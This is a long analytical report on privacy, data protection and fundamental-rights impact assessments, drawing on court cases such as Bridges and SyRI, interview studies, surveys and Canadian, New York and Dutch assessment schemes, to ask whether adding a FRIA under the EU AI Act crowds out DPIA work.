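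After critics objected, the final passport rule added shielding material in the cover, a code to unlock the chip, and encryption. The PIA had missed the problem, and the improvements came through rule-making, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and invites comments. This fits Landau's account of one check making up for the failure of another. But by then nobody was asking whether passports needed a radio chip at all.

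The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted to put RFID tags in the paper forms that foreign visitors carry, so that it could record when they left the country by land. Each tag would hold only a number, and the traveller's details would stay in the database of a programme called US-VISIT. Bamberger and Mulligan report that the department's two PIAs for the programme were eight and 33 pages long, although their introduction gives a total of 48. The PIAs described the system and its data flows, and used charts to set out the privacy threats and the response to each. The department's chief privacy officer also met privacy and immigration groups, whose concerns influenced later PIAs and the system's design.

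The difference in length was typical of the two departments. CDT (2008), a civil-liberties group, told the Senate that most State Department PIAs were one or two pages long, while those at some other agencies, such as DHS, were 25 to 35. Length is a crude measure of quality, and here it may make DHS's assessments look better than they were. Both US-VISIT PIAs date from 2004, and DHS's RFID feasibility study appeared in January 2005, so many of those pages probably concern the wider border system. Still, a PIA is poor if it never mentions the technology it is supposed to assess.

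DHS dropped the tags in February 2007. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the PIA process greatly helped expose the plan's faults. But tests at border crossings had already shown that the tags were unreliable. The tags also could not prove that the person leaving was the one who had arrived. The plan might well have failed even without a PIA.

### Rank, staff and outside scrutiny

Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the gap to three differences between the departments. DHS's chief privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, was respected in the profession, reported directly to the secretary, and kept both the department and the White House from editing PIAs. At the State Department, privacy was one of many responsibilities of the assistant secretary for administration, a post that was vacant for more than a year from May 2005.

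Kelly also hired lawyers, technologists and people who had worked on privacy in business, and placed privacy officers inside the operating units, including US-VISIT. The State Department relied on civil servants who lacked her authority, though some were very experienced.

The third difference was an advisory committee of outside experts, mostly from companies and universities, who set their own agenda and questioned officials from across DHS. But the committee cannot explain the two PIAs, because DHS announced its first members in February 2005, after both PIAs were finished. The evidence for Kelly's influence is also weaker than it looks, since much of it comes from an interview with her.

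DHS wrote better PIAs than the State Department despite having one more privacy law to satisfy, which does not fit a simple claim that quality falls as regimes multiply. The additional law, which created DHS, required it to have a privacy officer whose responsibilities included PIAs. DHS's PIAs were better even though it had a weaker obligation under the law the two agencies shared, because OMB let agencies decide whether to assess systems that held information about foreigners. But the additional law also gave DHS a senior privacy post, and the theory of divided effort predicts harm only when a new duty is added without resources. The comparison supports few other conclusions because it covers only two agencies, one of which was new and had few established habits.

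DHS did not keep its advantage for long. After Kelly resigned, her post was vacant for ten months, and a new secretary moved some of the privacy office's authority to a central policy office. By May 2006, the two departments had almost swapped roles. Route Fifty's *State to DHS* (2006) reports that, as they planned a card for border crossers, the State Department, chastened by the passport affair, was warning DHS against long-range RFID. DHS was determined to use it, despite a critical report issued through its own privacy office. Its advisory committee published a draft sceptical of RFID in identity cards but did not adopt it at its September meeting, as a member recounts in the Cato Institute's *Should Government Identity Documents Use RFID?*. The assessment duties had barely changed since 2004, so a change in their number is unlikely to explain the department's new attitude.

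### Counting the missing assessments

According to agencies' own figures in OMB's fiscal year 2006 report to Congress, which Bamberger and Mulligan cite, 16% of the systems across the government that needed a PIA lacked a complete or current one. The share was much higher at some agencies.

| Agency | Covered systems without a compliant PIA, 2006 |
|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | 76% |
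| Department of Defense | 63% |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 52% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 50% |
| Office of Personnel Management | 43% |
| Department of Transportation | 17% |

The State Department reported PIAs for 151% of its covered systems, and the housing department for 254%, because agencies used the terms differently. DHS, whose PIAs were the most admired, had the highest share missing of any agency in the table, while the State Department had a surplus of very short ones. An office that writes 30-page PIAs may complete them for fewer systems, in which case long PIAs would be taking time from others under the same requirement. But Kelly's departure or stricter counting would explain the 76% equally well. Whatever the cause, the number of missing PIAs is little evidence of the quality of the others.

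In 2005, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported that PIAs for data-mining projects at the tax authority, the Small Business Administration and the Risk Management Agency did not adequately address the law's requirements. The FBI had broken its own rules by writing no PIA for its project. In 2007, GAO found that DHS had developed a data-mining tool without a PIA, and warned that the department might have to add privacy controls later at extra cost. These audits and counts are about 20 years old, so they describe how agencies took up a new duty and are a poor guide to how they treat it now.

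Agencies also had to certify the security of their computer systems, which would have crowded out privacy work if it took up privacy officers' time. Bamberger and Mulligan mostly blame weak oversight for the missing PIAs and do not give security certification as a reason. President Bush did not keep the senior privacy post that his predecessor had created at OMB, Congress rarely asked about PIAs, and by 2008 nobody had challenged one in court. Bamberger and Mulligan also argue that agencies tend to neglect any goal outside their main mission.

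Security work could still have contributed without their noticing. The PIA counts come from OMB's annual report on information security, which also tracks certification, so a researcher could compare each agency's PIA and certification rates over several years. If PIA rates fell mainly in the agencies that hurried to certify their systems, security work would be a likely cause.

Their explanation draws on the history of the National Environmental Policy Act, which many agencies at first resisted. Judges then stopped projects whose impact statements were poor, and the Council on Environmental Quality issued increasingly detailed guidelines. Environmental groups could read the statements and sue. Privacy impact assessments had no comparable support. The law gave the public no say while an agency was writing an assessment, and a federal court refused to order the release of drafts to a privacy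 group because the agency had not yet made its decision.

### From voluntary PIAs to a legal duty in Europe

Before the GDPR applied in May 2018, PIAs in Europe were largely voluntary, and organisations could choose which projects to assess and consider any privacy issue. Article 35 made data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) mandatory, but only for high-risk uses of personal data. A shop that counts customers with a heat sensor that cannot identify anyone does not have to carry out a DPIA, though it might still want to ask whether customers find the sensor intrusive. Where a DPIA is required, it must consider risks to people's "rights and freedoms" in general, not only to data protection.

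A narrow compulsory assessment could have crowded out the broader voluntary one if privacy officers stopped looking at whatever the law did not require. Research cannot yet show whether this happened. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) reports that a 2024 systematic review of PIA studies by Iwaya and colleagues found many contradictory results and little evidence from after the GDPR. Researchers still dispute whether PIA methods are effective, whether PIAs should be compulsory, how far they can be shortened without losing rigour, and whether a truly independent PIA is feasible. Organisations seldom use the published methods.

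Wairimu and colleagues list nine earlier studies based on interviews or focus groups, published between 2011 and 2022. Only three begin to address the GDPR's effects. One held its discussions four months before the GDPR applied, another concerns smart cities in Belgium, and the third covers a single medical device company. Finding out whether DPIAs replaced broader PIAs would require comparing what the same organisations assessed before and after May 2018, including projects the new law did not cover.

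### Facial recognition in South Wales

Courts have examined particular assessments more closely than researchers have. South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019. Cameras on police vehicles or poles scanned passers-by, and software compared each face with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. When the software found a possible match, an officer compared the two images before anyone approached the person. The force may have scanned 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner who says he was in range of the cameras twice, took the force to court.

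The force had written both a DPIA and an equality impact assessment. In the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), three judges held that it had nevertheless broken both data protection law and equality law. (The DPIA fell under a UK law for policing that parallels the GDPR's Article 35.)

The DPIA failed because it wrongly assumed that the system respected the right to private life. The judges decided that it did not, since the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. Because of this assumption, the DPIA could not have assessed the risks that the discretion created or proposed measures against them. The judges rejected some other criticisms and accepted that the DPIA had tried to deal with the right to private life. The legal question was difficult, and two senior judges in a lower court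 had also found the system lawful in 2019, so more hours of work might not have saved the DPIA.

The failure on equality was more basic. Public bodies must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, but the force's only inquiry into the matter was an "Initial Assessment" in April 2017, which it never followed up. It had not checked, directly or through an independent expert, whether the software made more mistakes with women or with people from ethnic minorities. The manufacturer would not release details of its training data, but the Court of Appeal held that commercial secrecy did not excuse the force, because a public body cannot delegate this duty. There was no evidence that this software was biased, but the judges said the purpose of the duty was to make the force find out whether it was.

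David Cameron had dismissed the paperwork for this duty as box-ticking in 2012. The written assessment did not prevent the failure, which came to light because Bridges could rely on the duty itself in court.

One of the force's officers had reviewed 290 alerts and concluded that there was no bias, although 82% of the alerts for women were false, against 66% for men. The judges pointed out that he knew only about people who had set off an alert. The system deleted the data of everyone it did not match, so nobody knew how many women and men had passed the cameras. Any comparison of the error rates depends heavily on those totals. There were 84 false alerts for women and 124 for men. If equal numbers had passed, the software would have wrongly flagged men more often. If three-quarters of the passers-by had been men, a woman would have been about twice as likely as a man to cause a false alert.

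The DPIA recorded immediate deletion as a privacy safeguard, but deletion also removed data that the force needed for its equality checks. This is the closest any of these cases comes to one regime making another less effective, although the obstacle was the safeguard and not the work of writing an assessment. The force could have avoided the conflict by, for example, testing the software on volunteers, without keeping any bystander's face. A team that wrote both assessments together would have been more likely to notice the conflict.

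The ruling appears to show that separate duties catch separate failures, but this is partly because of how the lawyers framed the case. The barrister for the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, argued that the DPIA should have dealt with racial and gender bias. The Court of Appeal set this point aside because it fell outside the errors named in that ground of appeal, so the ruling leaves open whether a proper DPIA would have had to cover bias. The separate equality duty was still valuable because it let the judges deal with the complaint about bias after it had dropped out of the data protection argument.

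### Welfare fraud in the Netherlands

The Dutch government's *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (SyRI) linked records from bodies such as municipalities, the tax authority and the agency that pays unemployment benefit to flag people for fraud investigation. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including debts, housing and education, and did not require officials to tell people they had been flagged. In 2020, The Hague District Court struck down the rules for SyRI because they were too opaque to justify the intrusion into private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The government announced that April that it did not plan to appeal (ESCR-Net, *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands*).

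Advocates of the FRIA sometimes cite SyRI to argue that a DPIA is not enough. Cyber Ireland's *DPIAs Won't Save Us* states that SyRI had a "comprehensive DPIA" and violated the right to non-discrimination, but the judgment supports neither statement.

The government told the court that it had carried out one impact assessment when it made the SyRI legislation and did not need a separate DPIA for each project. It relied on Article 35(10) of the GDPR, which generally waives the DPIA where a law regulates the processing and lawmakers have already assessed its impact. The judges did not accept this without further explanation, because the assessment predated the GDPR and they had too little information to tell whether it met the GDPR's requirements. They also noted that the government had run only five SyRI projects under the legislation, so separate DPIAs would not have been a great burden.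 Human Rights Watch (2020) describes the facts more accurately, as a single DPIA from the system's initial rollout.

The Hague District Court found a risk that SyRI would discriminate, but did not find that it had discriminated against anyone. Officials had used SyRI only in what the judges called "problem districts", and the judges thought it might make connections based on low income or an immigrant background. Because the government kept the risk model secret, the court could not tell whether the safeguards were enough, and this counted against the legislation. The court also left open whether SyRI breached specific provisions of the GDPR, so it did not rule that the missing project DPIAs were unlawful in themselves.

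According to the judgment, nobody had carried out a DPIA for the individual projects, so it is unknown what a proper one would have found. This undermines the lesson Cyber Ireland draws from the case, that a different kind of assessment was needed because officials had assessed the system thoroughly and still missed an injustice. The Dutch judges also identified the risk of bias through the right to private life, which weakens the idea that only a separate equality duty can expose such a risk.

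In the SyRI case, each participating body had to check whether it was necessary to supply its own data, but no independent body reviewed the combined effect before a project began. The government argued that the separate checks amounted to a full review, and the court disagreed. Sharing a tax record or a housing record might be reasonable on its own, but the two together can reveal far more than either, and no single body was responsible for checking this. Several assessments of one AI system could leave a similar gap, even if each were done competently.

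A weaker version of the Dutch government's argument could return under the amended Article 27(4) of the AI Act, which lets an office complete parts of its FRIA by referring to its DPIA. If that DPIA is several years old or was written for a whole programme, the office will have to show that the assessment covers the system as currently used.

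## Interviews with the people who carry out assessments

The people who write assessments know how long each one took and what they put aside to finish it, whereas judges see only the finished document, and only after somebody sues over it. Two research teams have interviewed such people since the AI Act became law in 2024, and several organisations have surveyed them. All the respondents answered before the FRIA became compulsory, so they could mostly only predict whether assessments would crowd one another out. They know more about how DPIAs work now, which any later test of crowding out will need as a baseline.

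### Twenty-six privacy professionals

Wairimu and colleagues, who had found little post-GDPR research, interviewed 26 privacy professionals between February and April 2025. The participants worked in 17 countries as lawyers, consultants, auditors and data protection officers, and 15 were based in the EU.

Only five had carried out a FRIA, and two of them worked outside the EU, in Rwanda and Turkey. Sixteen had not done one or did not know what it was, and the other five did not say.

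Six participants raised concerns about what new AI rules would do to privacy assessments. Five were concerned about the number of assessments or the overlap between them. One of these, a German specialist, spoke of "assessment fatigue" and called the FRIA "just one more thing to do". The others expected more paperwork, overlapping laws or more work than an organisation could easily handle. The sixth participant worried that it is very hard to assess an AI system when nobody can tell how it reaches its decisions.

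Another five expected no effect on DPIAs because the GDPR already requires organisations to assess high-risk uses of personal data, including uses of new technology. One of them, a Swedish data protection specialist, welcomed additional assessments, saying that people in IT are "extremely reluctant" to do the right thing and that extra requirements protect users.

Wairimu and colleagues number their participants, so readers can check whether those who had done a FRIA were more likely to be worried. Of the five who had done one, two were worried and one expected no effect. Of the other 21, four were worried and four expected no effect. The groups are much too small to support a conclusion, but the five with experience did not agree with one another.

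Nobody in the study described spending less time on a DPIA, or doing it worse, because of a FRIA. In one small example of the opposite, a Dutch data protection officer who has done about 60 assessments uses several lists to look for risks, one of which comes from the Dutch government's template for assessing algorithms and fundamental rights. For this officer, the two kinds of assessment seem to be complements in Holmstrom and Milgrom's sense.

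### The state of DPIAs before the FRIA

The participants had plenty to say against DPIAs as they already were. The counts below come from the percentages that Wairimu and colleagues published.

| Difficulty with PIAs and DPIAs | Participants who raised it (of 26) |
|---|---|
| The organisation's culture, knowledge or resources | 23 |
| Coordinating colleagues and other parties | 14 |
| Judging risks and getting safeguards carried out | 13 |
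| People see the assessment as a burden | 9 |
| Weak enforcement by data protection authorities | 7 |
| No agreed method or guidance | 7 |
| The time it takes | 5 |
| Starting too late | 3 |

A Lithuanian consultant said that in 99% of cases an organisation makes one person responsible for data protection. Of the 21 participants who discussed consulting the people whose data a system uses, 11 said it rarely or never happened. Several said organisations mostly treat the DPIA as an afterthought, and six said nobody reviews it once it is complete.

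Privacy officers said in 2025 that they wrote DPIAs alone, late and without talking to jobseekers. If a researcher finds the same problems in 2029, that will not suggest the FRIA has crowded out DPIAs unless the problems have become worse.

The participants might not notice a slow decline in the quality of DPIAs. When Wairimu and colleagues asked them how they know that a DPIA is good enough, 12 had no explicit test. Nine checked whether it identified risks and measures against them, and nine checked whether it was complete; some gave more than one answer. Officers who check for completeness might even see an improvement after 2027, because a form that covers both assessments has more fields to fill in.

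Participants complained that data protection authorities rarely follow up on DPIAs. If market surveillance authorities follow up on FRIAs more closely, Holmstrom and Milgrom's substitutes case predicts that officers will shift effort from the DPIA to the FRIA.

Duplication also exists inside the GDPR. A French data protection officer complained that Article 24 already makes organisations assess the risks of their processing and that Article 35 then adds the DPIA, a heavy load for a small firm. The officer wanted one risk assessment covering everything the firm does with personal data. Abolishing the FRIA would therefore still leave such a firm with overlapping assessments.

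### One combined assessment

Wairimu and colleagues also asked about a "holistic" assessment that would cover privacy, security, human rights and other subjects together. Of the 23 participants who discussed it, eight named benefits and 13 named difficulties.

Interviewees who saw benefits wanted to stop collecting the same information several times. One also expected a better analysis, because an assessor who looks at all the risks together can see how one makes another worse. In South Wales, for example, deleting faces protected privacy but prevented a check for bias.

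Some of the difficulties were practical. A British privacy adviser imagined a 100-page document, and a Brazilian manager at an organisation with many specialist teams said getting them all into one room only sometimes works. Another British consultant feared an assessment "too high level to be properly useful" to anyone responsible for a particular area. The German specialist who had complained of fatigue liked the idea, but only with software that shows people the questions relevant to their system, since nobody will answer a thousand questions in a spreadsheet.

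A Dutch adviser who had done about 50 assessments said that merging a DPIA into a company's general analysis of business impact is usually counterproductive because it would "reduce the DPIA to 1 or 2 KPIs" (performance indicators for managers). This is the closest thing in the interviews to a first-hand claim of crowding out, though the cause would be a merger rather than an additional regime. The adviser was also one of the five who expected the AI Act to have no effect on DPIAs.

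The 13 and the eight do not show how many participants support or oppose a combined assessment. A participant who names a difficulty may still want one, and people tend to talk more about what worries them. That tendency can be strong. In a survey of 672 data protection professionals, published in the Confederation of European Data Protection Organisations' *Omnibus Survey Report* (2026), about 47% of respondents agreed with a proposal on when disguised data stops counting as personal, and about 28% disagreed. Yet nearly 80% of the written comments on the proposal expressed concerns, so the comments alone would have suggested strong opposition.

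Participants were more receptive to the narrower idea of combining the DPIA with the FRIA. Eight of the 16 who gave detailed views on FRIAs discussed this. An Italian privacy lawyer argued that widening the DPIA to meet the FRIA's requirements would "save money and time", but warned against treating the two as identical, since they have different aims. The amended Article 27(4) is close to this position.

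Wairimu and colleagues themselves point to two more obstacles to a fully combined assessment. Few people or teams are equipped to judge privacy, security and human rights together, and a combined assessment would take more time and money for organisations and the authorities that review it. A small office that merged its forms to save time might have nobody qualified to complete parts of the new one.

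### What AI developers and users look for

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed a different group, mostly people who build or use AI rather than privacy specialists. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on 38 interviews, held between summer 2024 and early 2025, about systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Twenty-six were with organisations that develop or use AI in five areas that the AI Act treats as high-risk, and 12 were with experts such as academics and staff of human rights bodies.

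FRA concluded that none of the 26 had assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Their assessments dealt mostly with data protection, technical performance and the legal or business risks to the organisation. They handled other rights informally, if at all.

| Area | Developers and users interviewed | Risks they raised | A central right that nobody mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 5 | Bias (all five); privacy or data protection (four) | Education |
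| Employment | 4 | Mainly bias | Choosing an occupation and engaging in work |
| Law enforcement | 3 | Bias (one); no particular risk (two) | Presumption of innocence and defence |
| Public benefits | 8 | Bias (five); privacy or data protection (five) | Social security and social assistance |

In the fifth area, asylum, all six raised bias, data protection or both, and five also mentioned a person's ability to challenge a decision. But two respondents from developers saw no risk to the right to asylum itself.

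The last column makes the respondents look more careless than they were. All the education interviews concerned software that assesses young children's reading. One school using it realised that it might underrate children who speak another language at home, and asked the developer to change the texts. The school was protecting the children's education, although it did not use the legal term. Article 27 requires a deployer to list specific risks of harm, not the names of rights, so an assessor who spots the harm has done the more important part.

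People in other interviews also missed the harm. The organisation using a system that predicts prisoners' behaviour told FRA that two audits had found no bias, but an expert said that the same system appeared to assign higher risk to Roma prisoners. FRA also has a stake in the conclusion that assessors need more guidance, because it called for compulsory assessments of AI's effects on rights in 2020 and is helping the AI Office with the FRIA template.

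Awareness of discrimination had grown since FRA's 2020 study, in which interviewees knew about risks to privacy and data protection but much less about other risks. Greater awareness did not necessarily lead to better assessments. One employer measured its system's bias by age and gender, which made staff more aware of the problem, but the employer introduced no new process or policy afterwards.

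### Did data protection narrow the search or start it?

Data protection has an established impact assessment, the DPIA, but other rights mostly do not. FRA's interviews are consistent with two explanations of how this affects what people find. The DPIA may have taught organisations to think of AI's risks as data risks and overlook the rest, or it may be the only reason many of them do any assessment at all.

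Two of the interviews fit the idea that the DPIA narrows the search for risks. One interviewee thought that their system was not high-risk because it does not process personal data. This person had applied a data protection test to a question under the AI Act, which classifies systems largely by their purpose. (The Act does let developers classify some listed systems as not high-risk, but for other reasons.) The second case concerns software that estimates how likely a complaint to the police is to be false. According to one expert, the police carried out no assessment because they believed the software processed no personal data. Another expert thought it did. Whether or not the reports count as personal data, the software may misjudge those written by people with a limited command of the language.

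The police case fits the other explanation just as well. Once the police had decided that data protection law did not apply, nothing else prompted them to assess the software, even though anti-discrimination law applied to them throughout. Other interviewees described a similar lack of pressure. One developer said customers showed too little interest in fundamental rights to justify writing internal guidelines. A developer in the asylum area asked for a template like the DPIA's, because such a template forces people to think about the relevant questions.

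Awareness of discrimination rose while the GDPR was in force, which suggests that the DPIA did not strongly narrow what people look for. In education and employment, interviewees talked about bias at least as much as about data protection. One recruitment company attributed the growing awareness to scandals over discriminatory systems. On the evidence so far, the DPIA does more to get assessments started than to stop people from seeing other risks, but people now apply its test for when to assess to questions it does not fit. That habit could weaken the FRIA in its first years, in which case the older assessment would be crowding out the newer one.

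A researcher could separate the two explanations by asking officials who regularly write DPIAs and officials who have never written one to list the risks of an AI tool from the same written description. If DPIAs narrow the search, the experienced group would list fewer risks unrelated to data. If DPIAs only prompt people to look, the experienced group would list more risks of every kind. The researcher would have to match the groups for legal training, since people who know more law would probably list more rights in any case.

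FRA's interviewees also described a more direct conflict between the regimes. To test a recruitment tool for ethnic bias, a company needs to know candidates' ethnicity, which data protection rules discourage it from collecting. One respondent called this a "paradox". Another company tests by nationality instead, which it admits is a poor substitute. Respondents who deal with public benefits and asylum reported similar problems. As in South Wales, the data protection safeguard hinders the equality check, so giving the assessors more hours would not help.

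Organisations may already be using the FRIA beyond its legal scope. An expert whose organisation helps others to assess AI told FRA that it offers a light version for systems that are not high-risk, and that many clients ask for extra checks that the AI Act does not require. The organisation earns money from these checks, so the expert has an interest in reporting demand for them, but fatigue would make clients less likely to ask for extra assessments.

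### Hours, budgets and new AI duties

Privacy staff report being overstretched. ISACA, an association for technology professionals, surveyed more than 1,800 of them worldwide for *The State of Privacy in 2026* (2026). Sixty-five per cent said their role was more stressful than five years earlier, and 71% named the rapid evolution of technology as a source of stress, up from 63% a year before. Half expected their privacy budget to fall within 12 months, and only 22% expected it to rise. In the survey's European edition, fewer than half were very or completely confident that their organisation's privacy team could comply with new privacy laws.

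Organisations are also giving AI work to privacy professionals. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that over 80% of them had taken on responsibilities beyond privacy (Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer, *Privacy Governance Report 2024*). When it asked which parts of an organisation have or will have additional responsibility for AI governance, privacy teams came first at 57%, just ahead of legal teams at 55% (*AI Governance Profession Report infographic 2025*).

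The hundred-hour example predicts crowding out when duties rise or budgets fall, and when both happen at once it is hard to tell which reduced the analysis. With separate descriptions, a 10% budget cut alone reduces the analysis in each assessment from 30 hours to 25, a third regime alone reduces it to 13.3, and both together reduce it to 10. A researcher who saw analysis fall after December 2027 would need budget figures before attributing the whole drop to the FRIA.

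Data protection officers were short of resources before the AI Act. In January 2024, seven months before the Act entered into force, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted its *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers*. IAPP's *EDPB coordinated enforcement sheds light on DPO compliance* lists the seven areas of concern, which include insufficient resources and training, and conflicts of interest. The new AI duties could make such conflicts more common. An officer whose employer puts them in charge of approving AI tools may later have to advise on the DPIA for a tool they approved, which would compromise the DPIA even if the officer had plenty of time.

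Other surveys are more positive. Nine in ten respondents to the IAPP's 2024 survey were at least somewhat confident in their organisation's privacy programme. Cisco, which sells network and security equipment, surveyed 5,200 professionals and reported that nearly all companies are expanding their privacy programmes as they adopt AI, according to Security MEA's *AI Is Reshaping Data Privacy and Governance Priorities*. An expanding programme could mean more staff or only more tasks for the same staff. Commercial interests also affect the more negative figures. Sypher, which sells privacy software, produced the *2025 Data Protection Professionals Survey*, in which respondents rated compliance with the AI Act as their most difficult task.

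DPIAs compete for time with other work as well as other assessments. *Evidence-based GDPR Optimisation* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, analyses 510 responses to the group's July 2025 survey of data protection officers and other privacy professionals. Respondents rated DPIAs as fairly heavy work that gives people limited protection. Checking on the companies that process data on an organisation's behalf may take more time than any other task. Four in five respondents regarded the contracts the GDPR requires with those companies as hardly enforceable and mere "paper compliance". A government that wanted officers to have more time for DPIAs might do better to simplify those contracts than to merge the DPIA with the FRIA.

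Of the respondents who worked for controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data, 82% told noyb that risk assessments arrive at a predefined outcome. If they are right, assessments were commonly a formality before any FRIA was due. The figure should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, noyb recruited respondents through its own newsletter and social media, and it used the result to question whether organisations should assess themselves. Second, a favourable outcome is often predictable because staff who expect a DPIA may never propose the worst projects, just as mining companies may avoid the worst sites.

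### What self-reports cannot establish

noyb also discovered that its respondents could not count their hours. Added together, their estimates for the various GDPR tasks came to far more than anyone could realistically work in a week. noyb discarded the totals and kept the comparisons between tasks, which is sound only if people exaggerate every task by about the same proportion. Suppose an officer spends four hours a week on DPIAs and four on answering people who ask for their data, but doubles the first figure because the work feels pointless. The survey would then show DPIAs taking twice as long.

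Repeating the question would remove much of this error. If the same officer later spends three hours on DPIAs and still doubles the figure, the answer falls from eight hours to six, which is the correct 25% drop. Survey organisers could ask the same officers before December 2027 and again a year or two later, in bodies that must carry out FRIAs and in comparable ones that need not. None of the surveys so far has done this. ISACA's yearly figures on stress come closest, but the answers in them cannot be linked to a particular duty.

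Officers also cannot observe the DPIA they would have written without the FRIA. If asked whether the new duty made their work worse, they would have to guess, and an overworked officer has a motive to blame the newest task. It would be more reliable to ask about particular events, such as when the officer finished the last DPIA, how many days it took and which safeguard it added. Wairimu and colleagues pushed participants towards real cases for this reason, but acknowledged that people forget and that they dwell on some subjects more than their daily work justifies.

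Even accurate answers about hours would be weak evidence of quality, since a DPIA can fail on a point of law however long it took, as the one in South Wales did. Self-reports are weakest where an officer sincerely believes, as Edelman and colleagues would expect, that a complete form is a good assessment, because that officer sees no problem to report. The 82% who called outcomes predefined are evidence that many privacy professionals still see the difference between the form and the decision. If that share fell in a follow-up survey, DPIAs might have started to influence decisions, or officers might have stopped noticing when they did not.

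## Reviews of published AI assessments and model reports

With enough published assessments, researchers do not have to rely on what overworked officers remember. Most reviewers of AI assessments have counted the documents and checked how complete they were. That gives a baseline but rarely shows how one assessment affected another. The closest anyone has come is a Dutch review of human rights assessments alongside privacy assessments from the same organisations.

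### Canada's questionnaires

Canadian federal departments must complete an algorithmic impact assessment for any system, developed or bought after 1 April 2020, that makes or helps to make an administrative decision about a person. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited an early newspaper report that departments had submitted only one, from the Treasury Board, which runs the scheme. By mid-2024 the government's open-data portal held around twenty. Nearly half of the published assessments covered systems at the immigration department, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

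The twenty assessments cannot be compared directly with the more than 400 AI systems in the register that the government published in November 2025, because the rule does not cover tools that translate documents or sort internal email, or systems that predate it. Calculating a compliance rate would require knowing how many of the 400 help to decide what happens to a person. The immigration department's large share is also ambiguous. The department may automate more decisions than others do, or it may just have got used to the form.

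Most of what is known about quality comes from the people who run the scheme. Officials told the World Privacy Forum that assessments improve when lawyers and subject experts work on them alongside technical staff, and that IT departments had often written the early ones. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* lists peer review, the timing of publication and departments' reasons for automating among the challenges. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* mentions a guide meant to make answers better and more consistent, so the answers presumably varied. These sources don't provide grades that a researcher could compare from year to year.

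The questionnaire asks whether the department has carried out a privacy impact assessment, and a "yes" raises the department's mitigation score, so the newer regime rewards work done under the older one. If this incentive against crowding out matters, privacy assessments should have become more common after 2020 for automated decision systems than for other government databases. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains that departments must also review and update their published assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions change, so successive versions could show whether the privacy work kept pace.

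### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. Each year they must have an independent auditor check the tool for race and sex bias. They must also publish the result and tell candidates that they use the tool. The auditor's main calculation is the "impact ratio". If a tool selects 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 is usually considered a warning sign, but the law sets no minimum.

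*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers drew a random sample from a list of employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, ranked among the top 100 providers of internships, or turned up in a pilot study. Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its listings on two job sites, and the researchers then asked employers to correct any errors. Of the 391 employers, 267 had open jobs within New York City's jurisdiction, so at most 7% of those had posted an audit.

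The small number does not prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. A company whose recruiters make the final decision can conclude that the law does not apply and publish nothing, and outsiders cannot tell it from a company that is ignoring the law. The title's "null compliance" refers to this ambiguity. The employers' discretion fits what Edelman and colleagues found with antidiscrimination law, where the regulated organisations came to determine what the law required.

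A later state audit suggests that weak enforcement explains part of the silence. The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The Comptroller called it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, according to the website AI Audits USA.

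The city's oversight of its own tools also drew criticism. A 2026 state audit found that the city relied on its agencies to report the AI they use, according to City & State (2026). The city replied that its March report had listed a record number of tools. The increase could mean that agencies were using more tools or that they were reporting them more honestly.

A law that so few employers visibly follow seems unlikely to have crowded out much else. But a careful employer that used to test privately for age and disability bias might now test only for race and sex, because the auditor measures those, or might stop testing a tool privately for fear of having to publish bad figures. To find out, a researcher would have to ask large employers in New York and in, say, Chicago what they tested before and after July 2023.

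### Five-hour sessions in the Netherlands

The Dutch human rights and algorithms assessment (IAMA, after its Dutch initials) is the nearest thing to a trial run for the FRIA. Utrecht University developed it for the interior ministry in 2021. Its 57 questions, in four parts, cover why an organisation wants an algorithm, what data and methods the algorithm uses, how staff will use the results and which human rights it affects. Organisations answer them in a group discussion, ideally including a lawyer, a technical specialist and the people who run the service.

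*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 pilots, mostly in 2023, with municipalities, provinces, the tax authority, the education inspectorate and others. The standard format was five hours of discussion, usually spread over two or three days, plus half an hour each for an introduction and an evaluation. Some groups finished early, while others found five hours too short, especially when they had to settle a choice about the algorithm during the session.

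Five hours understates the total time because every participant spends five hours. Groups ranged from three to 20 people, so a pilot took between 15 and 100 working hours, excluding preparation and follow-up. With the four to eight participants that Straatman and colleagues recommend, it takes 20 to 40. That is close to the 30 hours assumed earlier for the employment service's FRIA, but no single officer has to do all the work. If the privacy officer is one of six participants, the IAMA takes five hours of the officer's time, and possibly much more if the officer also organises the meetings and writes up the answers. Dividing the work like this should protect the DPIA, although it also takes up the time of technical staff whom the DPIA needs.

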